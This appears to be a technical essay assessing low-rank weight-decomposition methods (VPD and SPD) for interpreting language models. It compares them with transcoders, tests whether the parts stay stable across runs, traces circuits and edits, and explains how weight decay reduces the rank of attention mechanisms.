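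A more direct test would compare parts of different rank from the same model. VPD's grouping method produces components of higher rank. Groups and single subcomponents both have an importance on each input, so the intruder test would work on both. Random rank-one matrices of the same size could serve as a control. The closest evidence in the VPD work is the researchers' impression that most subcomponents were interpretable without grouping.

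### Where the advantage over transcoders disappears

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared how well VPD and two kinds of transcoder reproduce the language model. This matters because a clear explanation of a part is of little use if the network doesn't work that way. A per-layer transcoder imitates the neurons of one layer, while a unit in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and can write to all later ones.

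They replaced the neurons' computation in all four layers at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose. Counting active parts fairly is difficult because VPD uses two matrices per layer and a cross-layer unit writes to several layers, so they used three measures: active parts per module, active parts adjusted for these differences, and total active parameters. On all three measures, VPD raised the loss less at the same sparsity.

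But VPD trains its parts to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's clear lead disappeared.

The new comparison also required choosing whether a transcoder in a later layer receives the original model's activations or activations that already contain the errors of the transcoders before it. The table shows how much the loss rises for per-layer transcoders trained and tested with each kind of input.

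| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders did at least as well as VPD when the test matched their training, and far worse when it didn't. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust. Replacing a single layer with them raised the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

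Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating the layers. They attribute VPD's higher loss in the matched tests to its faithfulness. This interpretation is plausible, because a faithful copy of each layer would do about equally well in every test. It supports decomposing the weights, but not requiring the parts to be low-rank. VPD's stability comes from using pieces of the original weights and from training under many different masks, and both would be possible with higher-rank parts.

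### Do the parts stay the same?

People can only build an understanding of a network if its parts stay the same when someone reruns the method with different settings. Feature splitting makes this harder with transcoders. They used nearly all their units whether they had 4,000 or 32,000, while VPD's count of alive subcomponents stayed flat.

Bushnaq and colleagues then checked for splitting more directly. They counted a part as split if at least two parts in a larger decomposition wrote in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the units had split in the larger one. For VPD, 2.7% of the parts had split between the run with half the usual capacity and the run with four times as much.

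The 2.7% figure is low partly because a subcomponent needs at least two matches above 0.5 to count as split, and many have none. The best matches between VPD runs from different starting points average only 0.48 for writing directions. The pattern held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which makes this less worrying, but the flat count is better evidence.

The low agreement between runs is itself a problem. Transcoders trained in the usual way reach 0.81 per layer and 0.61 across layers, although those trained on the final output reach only 0.44 and 0.35. If VPD runs disagreed mainly because each one splits high-rank mechanisms differently, groups of subcomponents should agree much better than single ones. They agree only slightly better, averaging 0.32 compared with 0.28 for single rank-one subcomponents. Either this splitting explains little of the disagreement, or the grouping method doesn't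 find the right groups.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a person could understand every part found in one run and still get a rather different, equally valid set in the next. The labels would then describe a useful way to divide the network, but not the only natural one.

### One number for each pair

Rank one does have a clear practical advantage in attention layers. A head decides how much one position attends to another by comparing a query with a key. If a query subcomponent is $u_qv_q^\top$ and a key subcomponent is $u_kv_k^\top$, their contribution to the attention score is

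$$(v_q\cdot a)\;(u_q\cdot R_\tau u_k)\;(v_k\cdot a')$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the activations at the two positions, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that the model applies to represent the distance $\tau$ between them. The outer factors measure how strongly each position activates its subcomponent. The middle factor is a single number for each head and distance, and it doesn't depend on the text. If the query part had rank 5 and the key part rank 10, the middle factor would be a table of 50 numbers.

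This let Bushnaq and colleagues find pairs of subcomponents that work together. One query subcomponent in layer 1 activates strongly on verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remain". But it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, and rarely after "she" or "they", because a query has an effect only when a suitable key is present. This one interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one of which activates on "it" and the other mainly on "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there exists".

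The query subcomponent's reading direction alone would have been a misleading guide to its role, because it also responds to the verb in "she is". Understanding a rank-one matrix requires knowing which other parts respond to it, as well as what it reads and writes. The pair also makes mistakes, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### The princess and her crown

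A longer example shows the current limits of this kind of understanding. The language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for this prediction and kept 150, again using an adversary to test the ones they left out.

To trace the connections, they estimated how strongly each subcomponent influenced later ones, then worked backwards from the two largest contributions to "her". One path starts at "princess", which activates two subcomponents in layer 0 that respond to female words, among other things. In layer 3, attention carries this information to the next position, where it raises the probability of "her". Removing the last subcomponent in this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and runs through layer 2, where the model detects a verb and makes a pronoun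 more likely.

A person can follow this explanation, and it seems to fit a similar case. After "The prince lost", the model predicts "his". Of the 150 subcomponents in the first analysis, 95 also appear at the same positions in the analysis of this prompt, including those that detect the verb. The ones that carry femaleness are missing, and the subcomponents that take their place are less specific to gender. This suggests that the model predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman.

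The two paths are only a small part of the computation, though. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched again without random or adversarial masks, they found just six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to the two paths. With only these six, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model. But when an adversary switches other subcomponents back on, the probability falls below 0.0005. Many of the remaining 144 probably suppress competing predictions, but the researchers didn't try to understand them all. Even the 150 are incomplete, since an adversary can still lower the probability to 0.443.

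Some of the parts are also hard to explain. One subcomponent in the "princess" path also activates in unrelated contexts, perhaps mostly scientific ones. In a similar study of how the model closes brackets, the researchers couldn't work out the role of one attention subcomponent from its examples. All of these parts are rank-one matrices, so the difficulty comes from their meaning and interactions, which rank doesn't measure.

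### Changing a part by hand

If someone understands a part, they should be able to predict what happens when they change it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in layer 2 that activate on the first character of an emoticon and rarely elsewhere, even on the same character in other contexts. They replaced one subcomponent's writing direction with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

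This kind of edit is easy in a rank-one part, which has only one writing direction to replace. A rank-10 part has ten, and changing one of them would change the output only for some inputs.

For comparison, they used LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, to train a low-rank addition to the same weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the text around emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both places. They say they cherry-picked the task because a small number of subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. The edit shows that they understood this part well enough to reuse it, but not how many other parts could be reused this way.

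Christensen and Smith did a similar test on GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They decomposed it using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents. Two of the subcomponents in the first layer's neurons were active only for parts of Bryant's name, and one was active only for "Woods".

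Removing these directions from the original model greatly lowered the probability of the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, removing one direction for the first name and one for the last had the largest effect. After the removal, the model still answered Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The parts therefore seem to do something fairly specific, linking the athlete to the sport but not the sport to the athlete.

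The small number of subcomponents is less informative. The two sentences contain fewer than 20 tokens, so rank hardly limits what the subcomponents can do, as with the two "import" prompts. With so little data, SPD could even train the subcomponents to perform computations that the original model doesn't. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training. They also checked the edits on 100 artificial facts to make sure that the effect wasn't limited to the two sentences.

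### Training can lower rank by itself

Even when a mechanism in a trained network has low rank, the reason may be how the network was trained. Most training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of their squares. When a network multiplies two matrices $A$ and $B$ with nothing nonlinear in between, this becomes a penalty on the singular values of their product:

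$$\min_{AB=M}\tfrac12\left(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right)=\|M\|_*$$

To see why, suppose the product has strength $m$ along one direction. The two factors must then have strengths $a$ and $b$ with $ab=m$. The penalty $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is lowest when both equal $\sqrt m$, where its value is $m$. Summing these minimum values over all directions gives the nuclear norm.

Weight decay can therefore remove weak directions completely. Suppose the ideal strengths of three directions in a product are 5, 1 and 0.1. If the error for each direction is half the squared distance from its ideal strength, and the penalty is 0.2 times the sum of the strengths, the best strengths are 4.8, 0.8 and 0. Keeping the third direction would reduce the error by less than it would add to the penalty, so the rank falls from 3 to 2 even though the task is no simpler.

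Attention heads contain two products of this kind, one of the value and output matrices and one of the query and key matrices (with only a rotation in between). Bushnaq and colleagues trained their language model with a weight decay of 0.1, so its heads may have lower rank than the task requires, though the equivalence is only approximate with the Adam optimiser they used. The architecture also limits the rank, because each head works with 128 dimensions while the model's activations have 768. The product of a head's value and output matrices therefore can't have a rank above 128, whatever the head computes.

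Weight decay could partly explain why VPD found only 15 living query subcomponents in layer 1. The model that VPD decomposed was trained with weight decay, although VPD didn't apply it to the subcomponents themselves. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to the neurons, because a nonlinear function separates their input and output weights.

Low rank in attention is therefore not strong evidence that the mechanisms are simple, or that the network has packed many circuits into the same weights, since weight decay would produce low rank either way. Weight decay might still help people understand the network, because it removes the directions that contribute least. Training the same model with several amounts of weight decay and decomposing each version would test this. If stronger weight decay reduced the rank of the mechanisms but left the intruder scores unchanged, the lower rank would be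 due more to the optimiser than to anything that makes the parts easier to understand.
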